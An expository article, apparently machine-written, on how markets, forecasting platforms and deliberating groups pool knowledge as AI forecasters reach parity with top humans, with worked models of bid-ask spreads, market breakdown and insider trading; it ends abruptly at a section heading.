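# Human information aggregation after the entry of superhuman AI participants

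## How markets, forecasting platforms and deliberating groups pool knowledge

Information aggregation combines what many people separately know into one price, forecast or decision. It happens in stock exchanges and in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Forecasting websites, juries, committees and intelligence agencies do it without trading. AI systems now take part too. The company FutureSearch entered AI forecasters in a play-money prediction market in January 2024, and they outperformed most of the human traders there, according to its founder, writing in the magazine Asterisk (2026). The models they used were far weaker than today's. A participant that forecasts or trades better than the best people adds a lot of information, but it may also change what everyone else contributes and whether they keep taking part.

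### Hayek's problem

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account of why pooling knowledge is hard. Arguing against central planning, he wrote that no one person ever has all the facts needed to run an economy. They exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by many people. If a planner did have them all, running the economy would be a problem of pure logic.

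Hayek divided this knowledge into two kinds. He granted that a well-chosen body of experts might hold the best available scientific knowledge, meaning knowledge of general rules. He cared more about "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place," such as knowing that a machine is idle, that there is surplus stock, or that a ship is about to sail half empty. The person on the spot has this knowledge, and it is soon out of date. Hayek thought much of it could never reach a planner as statistics, because statisticians have to combine items whose differences in place and quality may matter for the decision.

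Private information is something a participant knows that is not in any public record. For example, a packaging supplier might see that a food company's orders are up by a fifth this month, which is a clue that the company's sales are going well. Public information is what anyone could look up, whether or not they can analyse it well. The food company's old accounts are public even if only a handful of people can understand the footnotes.

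Hayek's solution was the price system, and his example was tin. If someone finds a new use for tin, or a mine closes, the price rises and thousands of users economise on tin without knowing which of the two happened. The price gives them only the information they need in order to act.

### From a clue to a price

Suppose a prediction market lists a contract that pays $1 if the food company's quarterly sales exceed a stated figure. Buyers post the prices they would pay (bids), and sellers post the prices they would accept (asks). These offers make up the order book. A market maker posts prices at which others can buy or sell, and a taker accepts a posted price. If the best bid is 48 cents and the best ask is 52, the 4-cent gap is the bid-ask spread, and observers usually read the midpoint as a probability, here 50%. That reading assumes traders want no extra payment for bearing risk, an assumption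 that Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, consider reasonable for the small sums typically at stake.

The supplier puts the chance at 65%, so she buys contracts at 52 cents and expects to gain 13 cents on each. Once she has bought everything on offer at 52, she must pay 53, then 54, which moves the price towards her estimate. Nobody else learns why it moved. How far she pushes it depends on liquidity, which is how much people can trade quickly without moving the price far. If thousands of contracts are on offer near 52 cents, she can expect to make hundreds of dollars from her clue, but with only a hundred on offer she would expect about $13 and may not bother to trade.

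The supplier is an informed trader, meaning that her estimate of the value is better than the current price. The advantage can come from private information or from better analysis, so even an AI system that has read only public filings can be an informed trader. An uninformed trader has no such advantage and trades to hedge a risk, for entertainment or by mistake. If the supplier is right, a market maker who sold to her at 52 cents loses 13 cents a contract on average and has to earn it back from uninformed traders, who buy at 52 and sell at 48. The loss to informed traders is called adverse selection. When it grows too large, market makers widen the spread or leave.

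A market needs to reward people who have useful information, and it also needs counterparties with a reason to trade against them. Wolfers and Zitzewitz note that fully rational traders who started from the same beliefs would rarely disagree enough to trade. People trade in real markets because they are overconfident, start from different beliefs, enjoy betting, or sometimes receive a subsidy. Hewlett-Packard and Siemens both had to fund the accounts of the few dozen employees who traded in their internal markets. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also warn that a small group of highly informed traders can drive out partly informed ones until there is hardly any trading. Contracts on the next Supreme Court retirement and on the future of the papacy drew very little trade, although many people were curious about both.

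Markets that attract enough trading can forecast well. In the last week before each of four US presidential elections, prices on the university-run Iowa Electronic Markets missed the parties' vote shares by about 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.1 for the final Gallup poll. Thinly traded markets have a worse record. In 2021 the exchange Kalshi listed weekly contracts on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, which by Asterisk's count attracted about $8,000 of trading each. One contract was on whether German cases would pass 35,000 in the last week of December. It was priced at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it resolved "yes".

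### From a clue to a forecast

A forecasting platform, such as Metaculus, collects probability estimates, scores them and publishes a combined forecast, with no trading. The supplier needs no counterparty there. She enters 65%, and later the platform grades her with a scoring rule, a formula that marks a forecast by how close it was to the outcome. A common one is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If the true chance is *p* and she reports *f*, her expected score is

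(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the first term depends on what she reports, and it is zero when she reports what she believes. If *p* is 65%, her expected score is 0.2275 when she reports 65% and 0.25 when she reports 50% or 80%.

The platform then averages her forecast with the others, which can dilute her clue or remove its effect entirely. If four other forecasters say 50%, her 65% raises the mean to 53% and leaves the median at 50%. In a market, she could have bet more money on her view. On a platform, her weight depends on the formula. This is not always a disadvantage, because Wolfers and Zitzewitz see no guarantee that a market would weight forecasters with visible track records any better.

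Averaging a group's estimates works because individual errors cancel out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005), in *Group Judgments*, describes how 787 visitors to an English fair guessed the weight of an ox. Their mean guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. He explains such results with the Condorcet Jury Theorem. If each member of a group is more likely than not to be right on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the group grows. For example, if three people are each right 67% of the time, their majority is right about 74% of the time. If members are more likely to be wrong than right, the majority's chance of being right falls towards zero as the group grows. Adding people also doesn't help when nobody knows anything about the question. When Sunstein asked colleagues at the University of Chicago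 Law School for the weight of a space shuttle's fuel, the median answer was 200,000 pounds, far below the correct figure of four million.

A forecasting platform therefore depends on people who pay attention, know at least a little, and form their own judgments. Their usual reward is a good score and the reputation it brings, though some tournaments add prizes. That may be enough for a hobbyist, but it gives a supplier little reason to share information she could trade on.

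### From a clue to a decision

The supplier might also attend a meeting of local firms that are deciding whether to lease a larger warehouse near the food company's plant. She can tell them about the extra orders, and they can ask whether the orders were a one-off or whether the company is just stocking up before a price rise. The main attraction of deliberation is that people can share and question evidence in this way, which they can't do through a price or an average.

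But she has to speak, and the others have to believe her. Sunstein gives two reasons why people in her position often keep quiet. The first is informational. If three people have already said that business is flat, she may conclude that they know something and that her orders are a fluke. The second is social, since she can lose the approval of colleagues or superiors by contradicting them. So groups discuss what everyone already knows and neglect what only one member knows. He cites the US Senate's report on the Iraq weapons intelligence, which faulted the CIA for failing to use information its own employees had, and the inquiry into the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*, which found much the same at NASA. Discussion also tends to make members more confident and more alike in their views even when it does not make them more accurate, so a group's confidence is poor evidence that it has pooled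 its members' knowledge.

### What an AI participant may be better at

A "stronger" AI participant may be faster, better at analysing public records, able to operate at a larger scale or more skilled at strategy, and not all of these advantages add knowledge to the pool.

Speed means reacting first to something that others will soon see, and it can help the public. When the war in Iran escalated in March 2026, traders on the prediction market Polymarket quickly raised the odds of US inflation reaching 2.8% to above 90%, where professional economists might have taken months to publish new figures. But the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1971) pointed out that superior information can profit its holder even when it has no social usefulness, because the gain may come entirely from other people's losses. A trader who reads a press release a few milliseconds before everyone else is close to a pure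 example of this.

Better analysis of public records is harder to classify. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, compares two investors. One visits a supplier and finds that orders are unexpectedly strong. The other uses a powerful AI model to find a subtle pattern in reports that anyone can download. Both may profit and move the price, but only the first has added an observation that the public record lacked. The second has added an interpretation, which may be excellent and is new to everyone who could not have worked it out, but anyone with an equally good model could reproduce it.

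Scale lets an AI system read every filing and follow thousands of questions at once. This adds analysis, but it adds new knowledge only when the system also gathers facts that no public record holds. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot, because it turns local know-how into data that others can copy and lets one centre process far more of that data. Their example is Walmart, whose headquarters can now learn from checkout records much of what only a local shopkeeper used to know. They concede that rare situations and signals that people pick up face to face are hard to capture this way, though they expect these exceptions to shrink. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI can also move expertise away from the centre, since a capable AI gives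 a restaurant owner the forecasting and inventory skills that used to be found at a chain's headquarters. Walmart's checkout data are not public, so an AI system with access to them has private information in the strict sense. It needs that access because even a very capable system could not deduce last night's sales in one shop from the published accounts.

Strategic skill includes knowing when to trade, how to hide a large order, and what other people's orders reveal. A trader can have it without knowing anything about the event. Suppose a packaging supplier learns something relevant and starts buying. An AI trader notices the burst of buying, guesses that somebody in packaging has heard something, and buys before she places her remaining orders. The price reaches the right level sooner, but the supplier earns less from her knowledge.

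### Four tests of survival

Whether aggregation survives the arrival of such participants is really four questions, and the answers can differ.

1. Accuracy: is the price, forecast or decision close to what actually happens?
2. Private knowledge: does what individual people know, and no public record contains, still reach the output?
3. Participation: do people still take part and go looking for information?
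4. Cost: who pays for the result, whether through trading losses, wider spreads, lost prizes or wasted effort?

Markets made up only of people never pooled private knowledge very well, so perfect aggregation is the wrong standard for judging markets. Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder ran some of the first laboratory tests in the 1980s. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) summarises their results as showing that human traders pooled their private information in some market designs, such as those with a separate contract for every possible outcome, but not in others. In *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?*, Page and Siemroth (2021) re-examined a large set of experimental markets in which the researchers knew exactly what each trader had been told. Prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the private information.

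A market can pass the accuracy test and still fail the one on private knowledge. Suppose a contract pays $1 for every thousand cartons the food company sells, and a normal quarter's sales are 100,000 cartons. Two things move sales. A pattern buried in public shipping data adds or subtracts 10,000 cartons, and a change in orders that only the suppliers can see adds or subtracts 3,000. At first the suppliers trade but nobody can read the shipping data, so the price settles at $103 or $97 and always misses the final value by $10. Then AI traders who read the shipping data perfectly arrive, and the suppliers stop trading. The price is now $110 or $90 and misses by only $3. It is more accurate, but it no longer reflects the suppliers' private information. If the suppliers had kept trading, the price would have reflected both factors and the error would have been zero.

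Which of the two prices is more useful depends on who is using it. A shopkeeper who cannot analyse shipping data is better off with the new one. If the food company's bank runs the same AI model in-house, it learns nothing from the new price, but it would have learned about the orders from the old one. *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Bond, Edmans and Goldstein, 2012) draws a related distinction between forecasting price efficiency, how well a price predicts the value of the asset, and revelatory price efficiency, how far it reveals what decision-makers need to choose well. Its extreme case comes from a model by James Dow and Gary Gorton, in which investors do no research on a firm's possible new project, so the managers learn nothing from the share price and do not invest. The price correctly reflects that no investment will happen, which makes it a flawless forecast, but it does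 not help the managers decide whether the project was a good one.

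## How AI forecasters compare with the best people

Unlike the AI traders in the carton example, which read the shipping data perfectly, real AI forecasters make plenty of mistakes, and until recently they were clearly worse than the best people. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger contrast two predictions from 2025. The statistician Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen thought one or two. Cowen's guess looks much better so far, because by summer 2026 the best AI systems and the best people were too close to separate on the two main public comparisons.

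### Ten professionals against ten bots

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a regular tournament for bots called FutureEval. Most of the bots are commercial language models inside a program, or scaffold, that searches the news, collects several forecasts from the model and combines them. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 season, in which 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March.

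Ten professional forecasters, or Pros, answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus chooses Pros for their track record and how clearly they explain their reasoning. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had the last hour and a half of that time and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

To choose the bot team, Metaculus ranks the bots on the questions the Pros did not get and takes the top ten, so that a bot can't make the team through good luck on the shared questions. It then combines each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

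head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability).

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. When scores are small, one point is about a 1% difference in the probability given to the right answer. The last column below converts each season's average into a forecast on a single yes-or-no question, where the Pros gave 70% to an event that happened.

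| Season | Bot team's average score | Bot forecast that would earn this score |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The bots made no clear progress over the first four seasons, and then nearly closed the gap in less than a year. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives a p-value of 0.935 for the latest season's gap of 0.26 points. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large more than nine times in ten. But these figures imply a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could really be a few points better.

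People still do better than bots in individual rankings, though by less than before. Pros would have taken nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the top four. The best single bot in spring scored −4.51 against the Pro team, so bots came close only when their forecasts were pooled. Pooling all 274 summer bots, however, gave a much worse result than pooling the best ten. In spring, the Pros had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, they often won by more.

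Hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots in the spring tournament, which had a $50,000 prize pool. A trading firm with a better system would have little reason to enter, so the results may understate what the strongest private systems can do.

### The Metaculus Cup

People and bots compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season on subjects such as elections in Nepal. Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026) that people took the first two places in the spring Cup and a bot from the startup Preseen came third. Forecasters on Metaculus then gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August, with that Cup still running, a bot called laertes was first and bots held five of the top ten places.

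Luck has a large effect on rankings based on fifty questions. When Alexander checked the summer standings, only two of the people from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and one of Preseen's bots had fallen to 40th. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

Still, the Cup shows that casual forecasters already compete with bots that are more accurate and answer far more questions. A simple bot that Metaculus entered in the spring, with a standard prompt and a model from the previous year, finished 33rd among 1,130 people. Most of those people answered only some of the questions, though, and the bot ranked below the middle of the 54 who answered more than three quarters of them.

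A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He changed his mind partly because he now thinks hard-to-explain judgment matters less than he had assumed. People often use judgment as a shortcut when the full analysis would take too long, but an AI system can do the analysis. He says it can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from PDFs on the Ethiopian election board's site, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. The bots' main advantage seems to be finding and reading public information like this.

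### ForecastBench and the missing superforecasters

The second comparison uses superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports results from the institute's own benchmark. Half of the questions are generated automatically from data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. For each leading system, the institute tested the hypothesis that the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-values were 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All are above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting such a hypothesis, but the evidence for parity is weaker for the last three, because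 a gap as large as theirs would occur only about one time in seven if they were as accurate as the superforecasters.

Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. The institute considers these questions the better test because they often concern one-off events, where looking up a base rate is not enough.

The main weakness is that the institute last polled superforecasters in 2024, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) shows how much the comparison depends on that one round. Thirty-nine superforecasters each forecast once, on 21 July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. The AI systems answered different, later questions, so the benchmark has to adjust for difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. The superforecasters scored 0.0830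 and the market 0.1003, a lead of 0.0173. Cassi's lead on its own questions was 0.0220. Comparing these leads assumes that beating a market by a given amount was as hard in 2024 as in 2026. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, the method is unfair to Cassi.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, reported in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* in April 2026 that superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. On this index, always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. By August, Cassi led by 76.6 to 75.6. In *Not So Fast*, its reply to the parity claim, Good Judgment argues that the method is unfair to people because the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise as news comes in. The company has a commercial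 interest in the answer, but its objection is fair. The Forecasting Research Institute also warns that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026.

Good Judgment also objected that entrants could see a recent market price for each market question, an objection that matters more for information aggregation. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. Dominus compared 527 entries with the prices they saw and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price. None demonstrably beat it after a correction for multiple testing, though Cassi and the superforecasters, who also saw the prices, came closest. The benchmark's own baseline models, which lack the research tools of the top entries, scored 51.5 on the index without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price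 unchanged would have scored 70.93.

So an AI forecaster can score well on these questions largely by using knowledge that other people have already put into the price. Such a forecaster adds little new information, and it would probably become less accurate if those people stopped trading. This criticism applies much less to Cassi, which appears to add some information beyond the price. It also doesn't directly apply to FutureEval, where Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots.

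### Why an equal forecaster can earn more

At a prediction market conference in June 2026, one founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the exchange Kalshi in seven months. Another said his company's system was beating the stock market by 25%, with a portfolio built so that its returns did not depend on the market's direction. The Astral Codex Ten post identifies the companies as Preseen and FutureSearch. Alexander believes both men, but trading records are better evidence than founders' own accounts of their products, partly because founders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it at a conference.

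Trading profit depends on how many mispriced contracts a trader can find as well as on how accurate each forecast is, so the Kalshi story is compatible with the tournament results, in which Preseen's bots were roughly level with good human forecasters. A skilled person might need several hours to find a mispriced market and several more to work out the right probability, and can then invest perhaps a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. FutureSearch's system answered one of Alexander's questions in five minutes for $8.

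Suppose that one market in five is mispriced by 5 cents, and that a trader can buy 2,000 contracts before the price corrects. Each mispriced market is then worth $100 on average. A person who spends four hours on every market needs twenty hours to find a mispriced one and earns $5 an hour, so she stops. If an AI system with the same accuracy spends $40 to find one, it keeps $60, and it makes $6,000 a week if it checks 500 markets. It will also trade in small markets that skilled people would have ignored, which can make prices there more accurate.

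This kind of profit runs out, though. Alexander asked the Kalshi trader whether he could multiply his money that much again, and he said no. His AI had already taken the easy money, and other people with similar systems were starting to compete for the rest. The $2 million is therefore weak evidence of superhuman forecasting, but it is a good reason to expect that people who used to make a modest living from the same mistakes will find it harder to do so.

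### Is there a ceiling near the human level?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. In a passage that the Astral Codex Ten post quotes, they argue that such events have a high "irreducible error" (error from randomness in the events themselves) and that good human forecasters are already close to this limit. In chess, by contrast, human limitations left machines a lot of room to improve.

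A perfect forecaster can have only a slightly better Brier score than a good one. If an event has a true chance of 70%, a forecaster who says 70% expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, where lower is better. A person who says 65% expects 0.2125, so a perfect forecast would improve her score by only about 1%.

But the size of the irreducible part depends on what a forecaster can find out. Suppose an obscure public file contains a clue that raises the chance to 90% in half of all cases and lowers it to 50% in the other half. Someone who reads the file expects a score of 0.09 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. The average is 0.17, well below the supposed floor of 0.21. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore holds only if the best people have already found nearly all the useful evidence. That is plausible for a US presidential election, which thousands of analysts follow, but much less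 plausible for results buried in Amharic PDFs.

Even if they are right about accuracy, a small edge can be worth a lot of money. A forecaster who says 65% when the true chance is 70% barely hurts her Brier score, but if she sells contracts at 65 cents to someone who knows the true chance, she loses 5 cents on each, on average. A market could therefore become unprofitable for people long before AI was clearly ahead on a scoring rule.

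The recent trend counts against a ceiling at the human level, but not decisively. Metaculus has found that standard models gain about 0.9 points a month on its skill scale. In July Alexander put the best scaffolded systems at about 31 on that scale and the Pros at 36. At that rate, AI would reach parity in about six months and have a clear lead by mid-2027. The head-to-head scores fit this only loosely. They rose sharply between mid-2025 and spring 2026, but by just one point the following season, which Wilson found was not statistically significant. These scores are consistent with levelling off at the human level, but also with steady progress, because 0.9 points a month adds up to less than four points over a four-month season, too little to stand out from the noise. Alexander, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor on most things, says he has found no decisive refutation of the predicted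 ceiling and expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year.

De Neufville says that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis, so an AI that matches the best people may increasingly be matching people who have AI help.

In general forecasting, the AI systems that have entered markets and platforms so far are about as accurate as the best people and cost much less to run. Researchers can therefore test how ordinary participants respond to stronger competition. To predict how the best people would respond to AI that clearly outperforms them, researchers still have to extrapolate partly from economic theory and from fields where machines have had a clear lead for years, such as trading speed.

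## How better-informed traders widen spreads and can close a market

A market maker has to recover her losses to informed traders from uninformed ones, and she usually can't tell them apart. Glosten and Milgrom's *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (1985) turned this into the standard model of the bid-ask spread. In the model, the market maker has no running costs, doesn't mind risk, and earns zero profit on average because of competition, so the whole spread comes from adverse selection. The paper calls informed traders insiders, even those whose only advantage is better analysis of public information.

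### Deriving the spread

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, and the public estimate of its probability is 50%. Traders arrive one at a time, and each buys or sells one contract. A share *m* of them are informed. An informed trader has a signal that is right with probability *q*. She buys if the signal is "yes" and sells if it is "no". The other traders buy or sell at random.

If the event is going to happen, the next trader buys with probability *mq* + (1 − *m*)/2. If it isn't, she buys with probability *m*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *m*)/2. These two expressions add up to 1, and the two outcomes were equally likely to begin with. By Bayes' rule, the chance of the event once somebody has bought is therefore just the first expression, which simplifies to

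ask = 1/2 + *m*(*q* − 1/2).

This is the lowest price at which the market maker breaks even, because it is what the contract is worth given that somebody wanted to buy it. The bid is the same distance below 1/2, so

spread = *m*(2*q* − 1).

If a fifth of traders are informed and their signals are right 60% of the time, the ask is 52 cents and the spread is 4 cents. If the signals improve to 90%, the ask rises to 58 cents and the spread to 16. Out of 100 buyers, the 20 who are informed now pay 58 cents for contracts worth 90 on average, which costs the market maker $6.40. The other 80 overpay by 8 cents each, which covers that loss.

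A wider spread also hurts people with modest private knowledge. The packaging supplier who puts the chance at 65% expects to gain 13 cents a contract when the ask is 52 cents, but only 7 cents when it is 58. Someone whose information suggests a 57% chance would have bought at 52 cents but now stays out, so the price doesn't reflect what she knows.

AI systems that forecast no better than good human forecasters, but are cheap enough to run in every market, would raise the informed share of traders (*m*) rather than their accuracy (*q*). At an accuracy of 60%, raising the informed share from a fifth to a half widens the spread from 4 cents to 10.

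Although better-informed traders widen the spread, they also bring the price to the truth sooner. Each purchase multiplies the market maker's odds on the event by 52/48 when signals are 60% accurate, and by 58/42 when they are 90% accurate. If the event is going to happen, moving the price from 50% to 90% takes about 700 trades on average with the less accurate signals and 44 with the more accurate ones. The spread also narrows again as the price approaches the truth. Glosten and Milgrom found a similar trade-off in an example where doubling the share of insiders from 10% to 20% roughly doubled the spread but made the market absorb their information about four times as fast.

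This speed depends on the informed traders having independent signals. If they all run the same AI model, their trades reveal only that model's signal, and the price stops near 90% or 10% even when the model is wrong.

### When uninformed traders can leave

We have assumed so far that uninformed traders will pay any spread. Glosten and Milgrom show that such a market never closes, because as the market maker raises the ask, her losses to informed buyers shrink towards zero while her gains from everyone else keep growing. But people who trade to hedge a risk or for fun will stop trading if the spread gets too wide.

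Suppose that the informed traders have a mass of 0.2 and the uninformed 0.8, and that each uninformed trader gets some benefit from trading, spread evenly across the group from 0 to 20 cents. Let *h* be the half-spread in dollars, the distance from 50 cents to the ask or the bid. An uninformed trader stays only if her benefit is larger than *h*, so a fraction 1 − 5*h* of them stay. The market maker earns *h* from each of these and loses *q* − 1/2 − *h* to each informed trader. She breaks even when

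0.8*h*(1 − 5*h*) = 0.2(*q* − 1/2 − *h*),

which simplifies to

*h*(1 − 4*h*) = 0.2(*q* − 1/2).

The left side reaches its maximum of 1/16 when *h* is 12.5 cents. Once *q* passes 0.8125, the right side exceeds 1/16, so no half-spread works.

| Accuracy of informed traders | Half-spread if nobody leaves | Half-spread if uninformed traders can leave | Uninformed traders who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 cents | 2.2 cents | 89% |
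| 70% | 4.0 cents | 5.0 cents | 75% |
| 80% | 6.0 cents | 10.0 cents | 50% |
| 81.25% | 6.25 cents | 12.5 cents | 37.5% |
| 90% | 8.0 cents | none | 0% |

The market closes suddenly. At 81.25% more than a third of the uninformed traders are still there, and at any higher accuracy there is no market at all. With 90% accuracy, it unravels like this:

1. With everyone present, the market maker needs a half-spread of 8 cents.
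2. At 8 cents, 40% of the uninformed traders leave. The informed are now 29% of those remaining, so she needs 11.8 cents.
3. At 11.8 cents, 59% of the uninformed have left. The informed are 38% of the market and she needs 15.1 cents.
4. At 15.1 cents, 76% have left. The informed are just over half the market and she needs 20.2 cents, which is more than trading is worth to any uninformed trader.

The last uninformed traders then leave, and she can't make money from those who remain. With 60% accuracy, the same process starts at 2.0 cents, rises to 2.17 and settles at about 2.2.

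In this example, slightly better-informed traders can't close the market, however many there are. At 60% accuracy their edge is 10 cents, so a half-spread of 10 cents would leave them nothing to gain, and half of the uninformed traders would still pay it. The market can close only if the informed traders' edge is larger than the biggest benefit anyone gets from trading, which here requires accuracy above 70%. The thresholds come from invented numbers, but the logic suggests that AI on a par with good human forecasters would make trading more expensive, and that much more accurate AI could close the market.

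A closed market also tends to stay closed, because without trades no information is revealed and the market maker faces the same risk the next day. Glosten and Milgrom conclude that trading resumes only when the insiders leave or their information comes out some other way, such as through a news report. They suggest that a market maker with some monopoly power could keep the market open by accepting losses on early trades and recovering them later. A subsidy could also keep the market open.

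### How one informed trader hides

Everyone in that model trades a single contract, but a well-funded AI trader also has to choose how much to buy. In Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, one informed trader submits an order that arrives mixed in with random orders from uninformed traders. Market makers see only the total and set the price at their best estimate given that total:

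new price = old price + λ × (informed order + uninformed orders).

The Greek letter λ (lambda) measures price impact, or how far the price moves for each contract bought. If *S* is the typical size (the standard deviation) of what the informed trader knows and the market makers don't, and *U* is the typical size of the uninformed orders, then with a single round of trading

λ = *S* / (2*U*).

The contract on the food company's carton sales is now priced at $100. One AI trader can read the shipping data, which typically change the contract's estimated value by $10, and uninformed orders typically add up to a net 1,000 contracts bought or sold. λ is then half a cent per contract. Suppose the AI works out that the contract is worth $110. On average, buying 2,000 contracts would raise the price to $110 and earn it nothing, while buying 500 would raise the price to $102.50 and earn it $3,750.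 Its best order is 1,000 contracts, which raises the price to $105 and earns $5,000. One round of trading therefore reveals about half of what the AI knows.

The market makers break even, so the $5,000 comes from the uninformed traders. If three quarters of their orders disappear, λ rises to 2 cents and the AI's profit falls to $1,250. The price stays as informative as before because the AI cuts its own order in proportion. But this result depends on Kyle's trader already having the information. Someone who had to spend $2,000 on research to get it would no longer find it worthwhile.

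With many rounds of trading, the AI can split its order into small pieces and hide them among the uninformed orders. This raises its profit but still reveals its information. Uninformed purchases and sales are unrelated and tend to cancel out over the day, whereas the AI keeps buying as long as the price is below $110. Market makers can see that total orders lean towards buying, even if they never learn who is responsible. Kyle shows that when trading is continuous, the information enters the price at a constant rate and is fully reflected by the close. The AI's expected profit in this case doubles to $10,000.

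In other models, the lone informed trader reveals her information faster or hides it better. Chau and Vayanos (2008), in *Strong-form efficiency with monopolistic insiders*, find that she reveals it almost at once in a market with no closing date. Laffont and Maskin argue that a large informed trader will often prefer a price that reveals nothing, if the asset's return doesn't vary too much. Vives (2009), in *Information and Learning in Markets*, reviews models in which an insider trades against her own information to mislead the market. So slow trading alone doesn't keep information out of the price, but a skilled strategic trader may have better ways to keep it out.

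### Why anyone takes the other side

Kyle assumes that uninformed traders take part and lose money. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, instead assume that everyone is rational. Suppose that traders dislike risk, agree on what any evidence would mean, and have already made every trade worth making for reasons such as hedging. Some of them then receive private information. By the no-trade theorem, they still won't trade if it is common knowledge that each side finds the deal acceptable (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on).

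The reason is that the other person's willingness to bet is bad news. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx Theorem, after the comedian's joke about refusing to join any club that would have him as a member. Milgrom and Stokey illustrate it with two people who each know part of a clue numbered 1 to 5:

| Clue | Chance of this clue | Chance of the event given this clue |
|---|---|---|
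| 1 | 25% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 75% |
| 5 | 25% | 20% |

Suppose Ann will win $1 from Ben if the event happens and pay him $1 if it doesn't. Ann can't tell clue 1 from clue 2, or clue 3 from clue 4. Ben can't tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. The clue is 3. Ann knows only that it is 3 or 4, which makes the event 67% likely, and Ben knows only that it is 2 or 3, which makes the event 33% likely, so they both want to bet.

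But Ann should consider when Ben would agree to bet. If the clue were 4, Ben would know only that it was 4 or 5. He would also know that Ann recognises clue 5 and would refuse to bet on it, so he would infer from her acceptance that the clue was 4. The event is 75% likely when the clue is 4, so Ben would refuse. He therefore accepts only if the clue is 3, when the bet is a coin toss. Ben can reason about Ann in the same way, and if they dislike risk even slightly, neither will bet.

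A casual trader on a prediction market who knows that many of her counterparties are excellent AI forecasters has even more reason to ask why one of them wants to sell to her. Glosten and Milgrom point out that if everyone in their model traded only on information, the market maker would set a spread so wide that nobody would trade. A market therefore needs people who trade for other reasons, or who reason less carefully than Ann and Ben.

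In principle the price could still reflect everyone's knowledge. Milgrom and Stokey prove that there is an equilibrium in which price changes reveal all the private information even though nobody trades. They admit that this raises the question of how the information gets into the price. *More on Arrow’s Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021), an essay on the blog Uneasy Money, objects that their assumptions skip this question by supposing that every trader can already calculate the equilibrium price. The objection matters for a real order book, where the price can change only after somebody posts or accepts a new one. The theorem also implies that private information earns its owner nothing, so nobody would pay to gather it.

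### Shin's bookmaker

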